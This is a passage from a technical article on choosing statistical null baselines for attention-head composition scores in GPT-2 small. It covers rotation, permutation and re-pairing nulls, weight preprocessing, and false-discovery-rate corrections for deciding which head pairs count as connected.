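| Keys match, queries unrelated | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| Both match | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the third row, the key connection is as strong as flat spectra allow, but the reordered score is 0.036, which anyone using the ordinary baseline would mistake for chance.

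These figures assume that the library computed the denominators correctly. Olah's correction describes only the four-matrix products. If the library had also reordered the two-matrix products in the denominators, those norms would have shrunk too, and the chance level would have been about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.125.

The error may also explain the remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices. If Elhage and colleagues drew the random matrices at full size and computed their norms directly, the baseline would have been 0.036 while unrelated heads scored about 0.010, so nearly every head would have appeared far below chance. If they used the faulty shortcut for the random matrices too, the two errors would have matched and the remark would need another explanation. They do not say which they did, and the correction does not address the remark. The remark is weak evidence about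 trained heads until someone checks it with correctly computed scores.

### What a score below chance can mean

Correctly computed scores can also fall below chance, meaning that head 2 responds less to head 1's output than it would to equally strong noise spread over all directions. This can happen in several ways, only some of which involve heads avoiding each other.

A strong connection between two heads can push other pairs below chance, because the second-layer heads share a limited space. Suppose the 12 heads of the second layer have flat spectra and their keys read 12 perpendicular subspaces, which together fill all 768 dimensions. For any first-layer head, the 12 squared key scores must then add up to exactly 1/64, so they average 1/768, the chance level. If one second-layer head accounts for half of the total, its score is 0.088 and the other 11 typically score 0.027, below the unsquared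 chance level of 0.036.

This kind of competition cannot lower the average over all pairs. Most pairs in a model can score well below chance only if the later heads read largely the same directions and the earlier heads write to other ones. This is plausible, because Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in wide models occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the others free. If later heads mainly read token identities and earlier heads mainly write to the free dimensions, almost every pair will score low. Training could favour this, because irrelevant output from other heads does not help a head look up tokens.

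The third possibility is that the low scores are due to chance. When each head acts along a single direction, the null distribution is so skewed that 68% of random pairs score below $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the median score at GPT-2 small's width is 0.024. Chance therefore predicts that most pairs of such heads will score below the average. Whether a low score is surprising depends on effective rank, just as it does for a high score. A score of 0.030 is 15 standard deviations below chance if both heads have an effective rank of 64, but only 2.2 if both have an effective rank of 10 (again on the scale of the squared score).

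A one-sided test hides all of this because it measures only how often unrelated heads would score at least as high as the observed pair. Unrelated heads would almost always outscore a pair that is 15 standard deviations below chance, so the test classifies that pair as "not connected", together with pairs that score exactly what chance predicts.

Looking only for scores above the baseline can miss strong connections as well as evidence of avoidance. If most pairs in a model score near 0.020, a connection that raises one of them to 0.035 is large for that model, yet it stays below the random-matrix baseline of 0.036. A two-sided test would at least show that the baseline doesn't describe the model's ordinary pairs, as would a histogram of all the scores with $1/\sqrt{d}$ marked on it.

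### How to simulate the baseline

The following procedure gives a null distribution for query or key composition.

1. Set d and m to the model's width and head dimension. Draw $W_O$ (d × m) and $W_V$ (m × d) for head 1, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (both m × d) for head 2. Make every entry an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Form $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for head 1 and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for head 2.
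3. Compute the score with the same code that will score the real heads. Record the score and its square.
4. Repeat with fresh matrices, for example 10,000 times.
5. Compare the average squared score with 1/d, which is 0.00130 for GPT-2 small. The reordered product would give about 0.00011 here, so this check would have caught the 2021 error.
6. For each observed score, count the simulated scores that are at least as high, and separately those that are at least as low. Add one to each count and divide by the number of draws plus one. The results are the two one-sided p-values. Doubling the smaller one gives a two-sided p-value.

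For value composition, draw $W_O$ and $W_V$ for head 2 as well and use its OV matrix in place of $W_{QK}$.

The standard deviation in the first step is arbitrary because the score divides out overall scale. The path-counting argument requires only that the entries be independent, with mean zero and equal variances, so uniform random numbers centred on zero give almost the same baseline as normal ones.

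A hundred draws are enough to estimate the average, but estimating the tail takes far more. A researcher can keep the chance of even one false edge among GPT-2 small's 28,512 scores below 5% by dividing 0.05 by 28,512, which gives a p-value cut-off of about 1.8 in a million. This procedure needs at least about 570,000 draws to produce a p-value that small.

With so many draws, it helps to avoid 768 × 768 matrices. The low-rank shortcut is valid for a trace, and the squared norm is the trace of a matrix times its own transpose. With $C = W_K W_O$, which is only m × m,

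$$\|W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V\|_F^2 = \operatorname{Tr}\!\left[(W_Q W_Q^\top)\, C\, (W_V W_V^\top)\, C^\top\right].$$

Every matrix inside the brackets is m × m, and the denominators simplify in the same way.

### Full-rank matrices give the right average and the wrong spread

A simulation that skips the factors and fills two d × d matrices with independent normal entries is simpler, but it does not match the rank of a trained head's matrices. Those have rank at most m, while the random matrices have full rank and an effective rank of about d/2, or 384 for GPT-2 small. The average squared score is still 1/d, since it does not depend on the singular values.

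A product of two Gaussian factors has an effective rank of about $m/(1 + 2m/d)$, which is 55. This is below 64 because its singular values are not all equal. Putting these effective ranks into the variance formula gives the following spreads.

| Random matrices | Effective rank | Standard deviation of the squared score, relative to its mean | Standard deviations by which a score of 0.0365 exceeds chance |
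|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank Gaussian | 384 | 0.18% | 12.6 |
| Product of Gaussian factors | 55 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| Rank 64 with a flat spectrum | 64 | 2.0% | 1.1 |

A researcher who used full-rank random matrices would treat a score of 0.0365 as overwhelming evidence of a connection, but roughly one random pair in six scores that high when the matrices are built from factors of the right shape. Elhage and colleagues describe theirs as "random matrices of the same shapes", which could mean either kind. The difference didn't matter for their purpose, because they subtracted only the average.

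Gaussian factors give the right spread only if trained heads have similar spectra. The draft blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares the spectra of random and trained QK matrices. It simulates products of Gaussian factors with d = 768 and m = 64, and measures GPT-2's heads with the participation ratio, another name for the effective rank. Most heads have a ratio close to the random value. The main exceptions are in the early layers, where some heads have one or two dominant directions. Larger models have lower effective ranks relative to their head dimension.

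On this evidence, the simulated spread suits the reading side of most heads in GPT-2 small for query and key composition scores. It would be too narrow for the early-layer exceptions and many heads in larger models, and would produce too many edges there. The post is unfinished and contains at least one error, a reference to layer 18 of a 12-layer model. It also does not cover OV matrices, which affect the spread just as much.

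### Gaussian matrices matched to a trained model

Random matrices can also resemble a trained model's weights in their overall statistics. Elhelo and Geva (2024) used this kind of control for a different score in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. To find which heads implement relations such as country to capital, they multiplied each head's OV matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The result shows how strongly the head promotes each possible output token for each input token.

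A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, for which the correct token is among the head's top-ranked tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Elhelo and Geva used the top 10 tokens for most relations and only the top token for copying. They classified a head as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%.

That threshold is low, and related words tend to have similar embeddings, so even a head with arbitrary weights might pass. To test this, Elhelo and Geva generated a random matrix for each head, drawing its entries from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the OV matrices in the same layer. They ran the whole classification on these matrices.

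In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models, which ranged from Phi-2 to Llama-3.1 70B. If the random matrices behave like heads with no function, chance accounts for about 2% of the heads that passed in GPT-2 XL.

These counts give no information about edges, because the score depends only on what a single head does to tokens. The design is still worth copying because each random matrix was tested on every relation, so the count of 5 already allows for the many chances each matrix had to pass. Subtracting an average, as Elhage and colleagues did, gives no such estimate of false positives.

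Matching the mean and standard deviation would have little effect on a composition score. The score divides out the standard deviation. A shared nonzero mean gives every matrix a common direction, which raises the chance level, but the mean would have to be about a fifth of the standard deviation to double the expected squared score. Elhelo and Geva drew each matrix entry by entry, so their random matrices have full rank. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, the spread of composition scores between such matrices would be about 13 times too small.

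## Baselines made from the trained model's own weights

The isotropic null fits trained heads poorly. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the misfit in GPT-2 small by pairing each of the four weight types (query, key, value and output) in earlier heads with each of the four in later heads, which gives 16 pairings. For each pairing, they computed the projection kernels of the head pairs, then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of these values and the normal approximation for random subspaces, which has a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.108. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

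### Where real heads depart from random ones

Three groups of pairings were far from random:

- the earlier head's output weights with the later head's query, key or value weights, which are the pairings involved in composition
- weights of the same kind, such as queries with queries
- queries with keys, in either order

The other pairings were much closer to the random distribution. Queries with queries differed most from it, and the earlier head's values with the later head's outputs differed least. Even for that last pairing, the observed spread visibly differed from the theoretical one. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests that use the theoretical distribution, and they call for a baseline built from observed weights.

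A baseline with the wrong spread can let through many unrelated pairs. Suppose the scores of unrelated heads in a real model have the theoretical mean but three times the theoretical standard deviation. A cut-off three theoretical standard deviations above the mean would then admit 16% of unrelated pairs instead of the expected 0.13%.

The 16 pairings also contain a control, although Yamagiwa and colleagues do not present it as one. When the output weights come from the later head and the query, key or value weights come from the earlier head, no information can pass between them. All three of these pairings had small divergences, while the same comparisons in the direction information flows had large ones. So the overlap between earlier outputs and later queries, keys and values is not something any two trained heads would show. This is encouraging for weight-based edges, but a KL divergence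 mixes differences in mean with differences in spread. The projection kernel also ignores singular values, so composition scores could behave differently.

For QK matrices, the misfit seems to come more from the heads' directions than from their singular values. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports effective ranks that are mostly close to the random value, as described in the previous section. It also reports that in most GPT-2 heads the largest squared singular value is about 4 times the smallest of the 64. For products of random factors with the same dimensions, the standard formula for large random matrices gives a ratio of about 5.4 (a calculation added here). Training has thus left the singular values of most heads about as even as those of random products. It may still have turned the directions anywhere, because singular values contain no information about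 directions.

In some larger models, including GPT-2 medium and some of the Pythia models, the ratio is orders of magnitude higher, and it reaches the millions in the most extreme cases. Some dimensions of those heads are then practically inactive. They barely affect the composition score, although the projection kernel gives them full weight. A null for composition scores in such models therefore needs to use the heads' actual singular values.

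### Five ways to randomise real weights

A baseline made from the trained model's weights keeps some properties of the trained heads and destroys others. A score above it is evidence only about the properties that the baseline destroys. The table lists five such baselines, which are proposals except for the published uses named below.

| Construction | Keeps | Destroys | What a score above it shows |
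|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate one head at random | Both heads' singular values, and the angles among each head's own directions | The head's orientation relative to everything else in the model | The heads align better than randomly oriented heads of the same strengths |
| Permute one head's residual coordinates | The same, plus how far each direction concentrates on a few coordinates | Which coordinates the head uses | The alignment depends on particular coordinates |
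| Shuffle matrix entries | The collection of weight values | Directions and singular values | The score does not follow from the sizes of individual weights |
| Re-pair real heads | Every property of each head | Which head meets which, or in which order | The pair aligns better than real heads that cannot communicate, or than other pairs from the same layers |
| Use the untrained checkpoint | Architecture and initialisation | Everything learned | The score rose during training |

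**Rotation** is the spectrum-preserving null. The formulas derived earlier give its mean and variance, so simulation is needed only for the tails, and it can take little compute. Each draw starts with a d × m matrix of independent normal numbers, whose columns are then made perpendicular unit vectors to give head 1's randomised output directions. If head 2's input directions lie along the first m coordinate axes, as in the projection-kernel calculation, the cosines are the top m rows of this matrix. Squaring them, weighting them by $p'_i p_j$ and summing gives one draw of the squared score. For GPT-2 small, each draw needs only a 768 × 64 matrix, and the same block of cosines can be reused for many pairs of heads with different spectra.

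**Permutation.** Reordering the 768 coordinates of head 1's output is a special kind of rotation, so it also preserves the spectrum. It makes sense to treat the coordinates separately because layer normalisation gives each one its own gain, and training can make some much larger than others.

Permutation matters most for heads that concentrate on a few coordinates. Suppose two heads each act along a single coordinate. After a random permutation, the squared score is 1 with probability 1/768 and otherwise 0. The mean is 1/768, as with a rotation, but the standard deviation is 28 times the mean instead of 1.4 times. A rotation spreads each head's direction over all coordinates, so a rotation baseline doesn't show this risk of a large chance match.

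One direction survives every permutation: the one in which all coordinates are equal. Let α be the share of head 2's squared reading strength along that direction and β the share of head 1's squared writing strength. Averaging over all permutations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \alpha\beta + \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{d-1}.$$

If both shares are 10%, the typical score at GPT-2 small's width is 0.105, nearly three times the isotropic level. The excess has no effect on the network's computation, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which removes this direction before head 2 reads the residual stream. Centring the weights before computing the score sets both shares to zero, and the mean squared score becomes 1/767.

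**Shuffling entries.** Shuffling the entries of a 768 × 768 OV matrix almost always raises its rank from 64 to 768, which makes the null far too narrow, as with the full-rank Gaussian matrices in the previous section. Shuffling $W_O$ and $W_V$ separately, then multiplying them and recomputing the norm, is better. But this still evens out the singular values, so a head with one dominant direction becomes one with many comparable directions, and its null is again too narrow. Beating this null is the weakest result of the five, since almost any learned structure in the directions or singular values could produce it.

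In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) tested whether attention heads in protein language models connect amino acids that touch in the folded protein, counting only attention weights above 0.3. They first considered two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any attention weights above 0.3. This showed that high attention weights were a product of training, but not whether they pointed at the right amino acids. So Vig and colleagues kept the trained model's attention weights and shuffled which positions they pointed to. Although they worked with attention patterns, the same difficulty arises when choosing how much structure to destroy in weight matrices, because a null that lacks an ordinary feature of trained models can show only that training produced the feature.

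### Re-pairing real heads

Re-pairing changes no weights at all. It comes in three forms.

The reversed form scores a later head's output against the queries, keys or values of an earlier head. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs for each kind of composition, the same as the number of real candidates. In the KL comparison, the pairings with later outputs apply this construction to the projection kernel.

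The weakness of the reversed baseline is that early and late heads read different things and write for different purposes. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. A late head that promotes a word may therefore write along directions that an early head reads to identify the same word. That overlap would raise the reversed scores without any communication between the heads, making the null too strict. The small divergences that Yamagiwa and colleagues found suggest that the effect is modest on average, at least for whole subspaces, but it could still be large for particular heads.

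Pairs within one layer avoid most of this mismatch, since both heads are at the same depth and work in parallel, so neither can read the other's output. GPT-2 small has 1,584 such ordered pairs for each type of composition. These pairs can also mislead, because their scores will be unusually low if the heads in a layer use separate parts of the residual stream.

The layer-matched form compares a pair of heads with the other pairs that connect the same two layers. A pair with one head in layer 3 and one in layer 7, for example, is compared with 143 others. Matching by layer is worthwhile because the ordinary level of overlap changes with depth, so with a single null for the whole model, some pairs would stand out partly because of the layers they connect. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the average overlap between heads in the same layer increases with depth for queries and for keys, and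 decreases for values and outputs. QK norms tend to fall with depth and OV norms tend to rise. Value-composition scores tend to be lower where the product of the norms is larger (a rank correlation of −0.386), even though the score divides by that product.

Layer matching can also miss real connections. Suppose 20 of the 144 head pairs between two layers are connected and score 0.08, while the other 124 score 0.036. For each connected pair, 19 others score as high, so its p-value is 20/144, or 0.14. Under the rotation null, with flat spectra, the same score would be about 190 standard deviations above chance.

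A null that held head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small fixed and swapped only the later heads would probably count the head's many connections as its normal level and subtract them. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero.) Yamagiwa and colleagues found that, for many later heads, this is the earlier head whose output overlaps most with their keys. It attends almost entirely to its own position, so it may pass what it reads there to much of the network. It is unclear whether subtracting these connections is a mistake, because later heads can also get the same information directly from the residual stream, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much this head contributes.

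No form of re-pairing can produce very small p-values. The smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 9,500 with the 9,504 reversed scores and 1 in 144 with 143 layer-matched pairs. Both are well above the previous section's cut-off of 1.8 in a million for all 28,512 scores. The scores also depend on one another, because each head appears in 132 pairs with heads in other layers. Re-pairing is therefore better for showing what level and spread are normal in a model than for testing whether a single edge is significant.

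### Shared directions raise the chance level

The main reason to use re-pairing is that heads may prefer the same parts of the residual stream. Imagine that every head reads and writes only within the same k of the d dimensions, but that its directions are random within them. The argument that gave an average squared cosine of 1/d now gives 1/k, and the typical score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

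If the heads of GPT-2 small used only half of its dimensions, k would be 384 and the chance level 0.051. A raw score of 0.05 would then be slightly below chance.

The rotation null doesn't account for the heads sharing the same 384 of the model's 768 dimensions. It rotates head 1's directions into all 768, which gives a typical score of 0.036. For two heads with flat spectra, an ordinary score of 0.051 would then appear to be about 49 standard deviations above chance, and every pair in the model would look connected. Permuting coordinates has the same flaw unless it happens to leave the shared dimensions in place. Re-pairing accounts for the shared dimensions because the re-paired heads use them too.

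Real heads are unlikely to respect a sharp boundary between used and unused dimensions, but the argument also works for softer preferences. The earlier derivation wrote the squared score as Tr(AB), where A describes how strongly head 2 reads along each direction and B how strongly head 1 writes. Average A over all heads that read and B over all heads that write, and call the results $\bar A$ and $\bar B$. Since the trace is linear in each matrix, the mean squared score over every combination of a writer and a reader is exactly

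$$\operatorname{Tr}(\bar A\,\bar B).$$

This equals 1/d if either average is the same in all directions. It is higher if reading and writing favour the same directions and lower if they favour different ones. For example, with strengths squared as in the score, half of the average reading strength and half of the average writing strength might fall evenly within the same 77 of 768 dimensions. If the rest is spread evenly over the other dimensions, the typical score is 0.060.

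The formula also gives a separate baseline for each head. Replacing $\bar A$ with the A of one later head gives that head's mean squared score with all writers, so a head that reads directions that many writers write to gets a higher baseline. Unlike a single average for the whole model, per-head baselines can change how pairs rank.

Attention heads in GPT-2 small share directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged the projection kernel over all pairs of heads for weights of the same kind and found 7.65. This is 21 theoretical standard deviations above the 5.33 expected for random subspaces. Random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap that much in a space of about 535 dimensions. The mean composition score for the same comparisons was 0.05, also above the isotropic value of 0.036.

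These averages compare reading with reading and writing with writing, so they do not directly give the chance level for composition. If heads all read from one region and all wrote to another, that level would fall. The value–output pairing is relevant because it compares what earlier heads read with what later heads write, and its overlaps were close to random. In GPT-2 small, then, there is good evidence that heads share reading directions and that they share writing directions, but weaker evidence that the reading and writing directions coincide. Computing $\operatorname{Tr}(\bar A\,\bar B)$ for each kind of composition would determine the average level.

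One could also repair the rotation null by rotating head 1 only within the shared subspace, which keeps the shared directions and still allows as many draws as needed. However, this requires choosing the subspace's dimension k, and there is no natural cutoff when the preference for some directions fades gradually.

### The start of training as a reference

Using the untrained checkpoint as a null baseline adds little beyond a simulation with random weights. The checkpoint's weights are also random, so subtracting a pair of heads' score at initialisation is almost the same as subtracting $1/\sqrt{d}$. The checkpoint is useful for catching errors in code, and it reflects the model's actual initialisation if that was unusual. It cannot distinguish communication between heads from shared directions, because both develop during training.

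Tracking the scores during training gives more information. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on ordinary text. The model had about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. (This is another version of the paper mentioned in the first section for tracking key-composition scores.) They estimated how freely the weights could change without affecting the loss, and used plateaus in that measure to divide training into five stages.

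| Stage | What the model develops |
|---|---|
| LM1 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | Common short sequences, as information about position becomes useful |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | Convergence |

The composition scores can be checked against the timetable. If key composition reflects the induction circuit, the score between the heads that later become previous-token heads and those that later become induction heads should start to rise around LM3 or LM4, while the scores for most other pairs should not. An earlier rise across nearly all pairs would suggest shared directions instead. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could not distinguish between these explanations.

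Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same kind of model one head at a time. They measured how much information each head's weights hold during training and found that the heads' curves start out alike and then separate by type, with previous-token heads and induction heads following different paths. They also note that the two-layer model behaves first like a model with no attention layers, then like one with a single layer, and starts to differ from the single-layer model only at about LM3. They argue that if heads in different layers coordinate to predict longer sequences, this coordination probably emerges then.

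That suggests the checkpoint at the end of LM2 would be a better reference than the untrained model. By then the heads have already learned a good deal, so their spectra and shared directions should be closer to the final ones, but the model does not yet behave as if its layers work together. A pair that scores well above its LM2 value at the end of training would have gained the difference after general learning was under way. This proposal has two weaknesses. Heads may align before the alignment visibly affects behaviour, and shared directions may keep developing after LM2.

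The method needs saved checkpoints. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, have 154 each. For models without published checkpoints, a researcher can initialise a new network by the same recipe, but this recovers only the starting point, not the weights from later in training.

### Preprocess the weights before randomising them

Standard preprocessing folds the layer-normalisation gains into each head's query, key and value weights and removes the mean from the heads' inputs and outputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed GPT-2 small's composition scores before and after this preprocessing and compared the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each kind of composition.

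| Top 20 pairs that stayed in the top 20 | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 19 |
| Key | 4 | 20 |
| Value | 11 | 18 |
| Total out of 60 | 16 | 57 |

After preprocessing, almost three quarters of the strongest composition scores belonged to different pairs of heads. Many pairs now ranked highly for both queries and keys, and high query and key scores appeared between distant layers, where only value scores had been high before. Across all pairs of heads, the correlation between the old and new projection kernels averaged 0.989 over the 16 pairings. The lowest correlation between the old and new composition scores was 0.546, for earlier keys with later outputs.

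Checking the average would not have revealed this. For weights of the same kind, the mean composition score was 0.05 both before and after, and the mean projection kernel rose only from 7.65 to 7.71. The subspaces also hardly changed, so most of the change in composition scores must come from the strengths of directions within the subspaces.

Yamagiwa and colleagues take the stability of the projection kernel as a sign that it may capture intrinsic properties of heads. That is a fair point in its favour, but the sensitivity of the composition score is not simply noise, because the gains are part of the network and stretch what the earlier head wrote before a later head receives it. Scores from unprocessed weights omit this stretching and also count overlap along the direction that layer normalisation removes.

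Some arbitrariness remains after preprocessing. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the product for a later matrix M is $M D\,W_{OV}$, and D belongs to neither head. The convention is to attach it to the reader, which gives

$$\frac{\|M D\,W_{OV}\|_F}{\|M D\|_F\,\|W_{OV}\|_F}, \quad\text{although}\quad \frac{\|M D\,W_{OV}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|D\,W_{OV}\|_F}$$

describes the same path with the gains attached to the writer. The numerators are equal and the denominators are not. The two versions also have different nulls, because the gains alter the singular values of whichever matrix absorbs them, and the spread of chance scores depends on those singular values.

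So the gains have to be applied before anyone builds a baseline. If a researcher rotates head 2's reading directions first and then applies the gains, the gains stretch directions that the head never read. The randomised matrix then has a different spectrum from the real one, although the null was meant to preserve the spectrum. Permuting a reading head's coordinates before applying the gains has a similar effect, because it separates each coordinate from its gain. When heads are re-paired, each reading head should keep the gains of its own layer. This includes earlier heads that act as readers in reversed pairs.

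This mistake is easy to make because software defaults change. TransformerLens, a widely used library for interpretability research, used to preprocess weights by default when loading a model. Version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, added a loader that leaves the weights unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. The same analysis can therefore produce different edges after an update, and a baseline saved under the old version is unsuitable for scores computed under the new one.

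## How the choice of baseline changes which heads count as connected

Suppose a researcher computes the composition score of two heads in GPT-2 small and gets 0.045. This example is hypothetical, as are the spectra and shared dimensions used below. Whether the pair counts as an edge depends on the baseline and on how many other scores the researcher tests at the same time.

### One score against three baselines

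The squared score is 0.045² = 0.002025. Its mean under the isotropic null is 1/768 = 0.001302, so the observed value is 55.5% above the mean. Dividing this excess by the relative standard deviation gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

| Baseline | Mean squared score | Observed value relative to the mean | Relative standard deviation | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
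| Isotropic, flat spectra (effective rank 64) | 0.001302 | +55.5% | 2.02% | 27 standard deviations above |
| Isotropic, effective rank 10 for both heads | 0.001302 | +55.5% | 13.9% | 4.0 above |
| All heads share 384 dimensions, flat spectra | 0.002604 | −22.2% | 1.84% | 12 below |

The heads' actual singular values determine the effective ranks, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between the first two rows. The third row does require a choice. The isotropic null tests whether the two heads align better than randomly oriented heads would, while the shared-dimension null tests whether they align better than is normal in this model, so a pair can pass the first test but fail the second.

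The result is sensitive to the number of shared dimensions. A score of 0.045 is at chance if the heads share 1/0.002025 ≈ 494 dimensions. With the 535 dimensions estimated earlier from weights of the same kind, the score would be 4.3 standard deviations above chance for flat spectra, though the estimate of 535 may not apply to composition.

### Correcting for 28,512 tests

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the mean of its null distribution. Mechanistic Validity's *B04 — Weight Alignment*, which describes a check on proposed circuits, treats a z-score above 2 as a sign that the circuit's heads are more aligned than random groups of heads. That threshold is reasonable for one test of one circuit, but if all 28,512 composition scores in GPT-2 small came from unrelated heads and followed a normal distribution, about 650 would have z-scores above 2.

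The earlier p-value cut-off of 1.8 in a million is 5% divided by the number of tests, a method called Bonferroni correction. On a normal distribution, this cut-off is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The example passes easily with flat spectra but fails with effective ranks of 10.

The normal distribution is a poor approximation in the second case because chance scores are skewed when effective ranks are low. Two pairs of heads with the same effective ranks can also have chance-score distributions with different tails. The next table compares three spectra, using the same spectrum for both heads and approximating the cosines as independent normal variables. This approximation is good when the head dimension is much smaller than the width.

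| Spectrum of both heads | Effective rank | z-score of 0.045 | Random rotations that score at least 0.045 | Score needed to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 equal directions | 64 | 27 | Practically none | 0.038 |
| 10 equal directions | 10 | 4.0 | 0.03% | 0.048 |
| One direction with 30% of the weight, 63 sharing the rest | 10 | 4.0 | 0.8% | 0.062 |

If the scores were normally distributed, the share of rotations in the last two rows would be about 0.003%, and we would expect one score as extreme as the example among 28,512 unrelated scores. The actual number would be about 9 if every pair had the second spectrum and about 230 if every pair had the third.

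Simulation gives the tail without assuming its shape, but the p-value must come from the formula given earlier, which adds one to both the count and the number of draws. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that without this adjustment, a p-value can be exactly zero. They calculate that with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and those genes would remain significant after any multiple-testing correction. For GPT-2 small, 1,000 draws per score would produce about 28 such false edges.

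With N random draws, the smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/(N + 1). *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares sets of attention heads in a vision-language model with 250 random sets, so its p-values can't fall below about 0.004. 250 draws are enough for a few comparisons, but the Bonferroni cut-off for GPT-2 small requires about 570,000.

### Controlling the share of false edges

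A researcher who wants a map of the whole model may accept some false edges as long as they are a small share of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{n},$$

where n is the number of tests and q is the acceptable rate. It then accepts the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

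With n = 28,512 and q = 5%, a pair that passes alone still needs a p-value below about 0.0000018. But if 100 pairs pass together, the weakest needs only 0.000175, about 3.6 standard deviations on a normal distribution. For 1,000 pairs, the threshold is 0.00175, or 2.9 standard deviations. Whether a pair counts as connected therefore depends on the other pairs' scores. With ten equal directions, the example has a p-value of about 0.0003 and becomes an edge if about 170 scores have p-values that low. With one dominant direction, its p-value is higher, and about 4,600 scores would need p-values at least as low as its own.

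The procedure also requires fewer draws if many pairs are connected. With 1,000 draws per score, it can accept edges only if at least 570 scores exceed all their draws.

The original proof assumed independent tests, but composition scores are not independent, because each head in GPT-2 small takes part in 396 of the 28,512 scores. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score for an unrelated pair must never make high scores elsewhere less likely. Two later heads that read the same directions fit this condition, since their scores with any earlier head rise and fall together. Later heads that read perpendicular directions can violate it, because an earlier head that writes more in one of those directions writes less in the others.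 A stricter version of the procedure allows any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 10.8 here.

Dependence also makes the result from any one sample less reliable, and a researcher studying one trained model has only one sample. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, ran 1,000 simulations, each with 2,700 correlated null cases and 300 real effects, and applied the procedure with q = 10%. On average, 9.1% of the discoveries were false, close to the target. But the share in any one simulation depended strongly on how widely its z-values spread, because correlation can make the null z-values spread more or less than theory predicts.

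### Estimating the null from the scores themselves

None of these corrections can fix a null distribution with the wrong mean or spread. With flat spectra, a chance level that is 2.5% too low (0.0361 instead of 0.0370) is 5% too low on the squared scale. That adds 2.5 to the z-score of every ordinary pair, so 68% of those pairs would score above 2.

Something similar may happen in practice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that 47% of GPT-2's head pairs have z-scores of at least 2 against a theoretical null, when chance would give about 2%. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that nearly half of all pairs are connected and that only about one in twenty of those is a false discovery. The pairs may well align better than random directions do, but a map that includes nearly half of all possible edges is of little use.

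The paper therefore estimates an empirical null from the observed scores. It groups pairs by type of connection and by the number of layers between the heads. Within each group it computes

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where C is the pair's coupling and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation if the distribution is normal. The median and MAD barely respond to a few extreme values, so a handful of strong edges doesn't inflate the baseline. The paper then converts the z-scores to p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.

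The conversion uses the normal distribution, so the 5% guarantee depends on the scores of unrelated pairs following that distribution far into the tail. If those scores are skewed to the right, more than 5% of the edges could be false. The method also assumes that most pairs in a group are unconnected. Efron states this assumption and works with cases in which at least 90% are null. If half of the pairs in a group of heads were connected, their scores would raise the median, and the method would treat much of that connection as normal.

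In genetics, the choice between a theoretical and an empirical null has reversed entire results. Efron applied the same procedure at 10% to two datasets:

| Dataset | Discoveries with the theoretical null | Discoveries with the empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer genes | 107 | 0 |
| HIV genes | 22 | 180 |

An empirical null can add edges between heads as well as remove them, because z-values can spread less than the theory predicts, as in the HIV data, or more, as in the breast cancer data. However, estimating the null's centre and width made Efron's false discovery rates two or three times as uncertain near the usual cut-off.

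The number of discoveries can also depend on how the empirical null is estimated. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) obtained 102, 144 or 214 discoveries from one dataset with three different estimates of the null. The estimate that gave 214 used negative controls, which are cases known in advance to have no effect. Reversed pairs of heads, in which the later head would have to feed the earlier one, could serve as negative controls for composition scores.

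That paper also used a check that would work for attention heads. If a null is correct, the p-values of unrelated cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real effects mostly have small p-values, so the distribution of all p-values should be nearly flat above 0.5. The null based on negative controls came much closer to this than the other two. For composition scores, an excess of p-values near 1 would mean that many pairs score below the assumed chance level.

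### Which choices can reorder the edges

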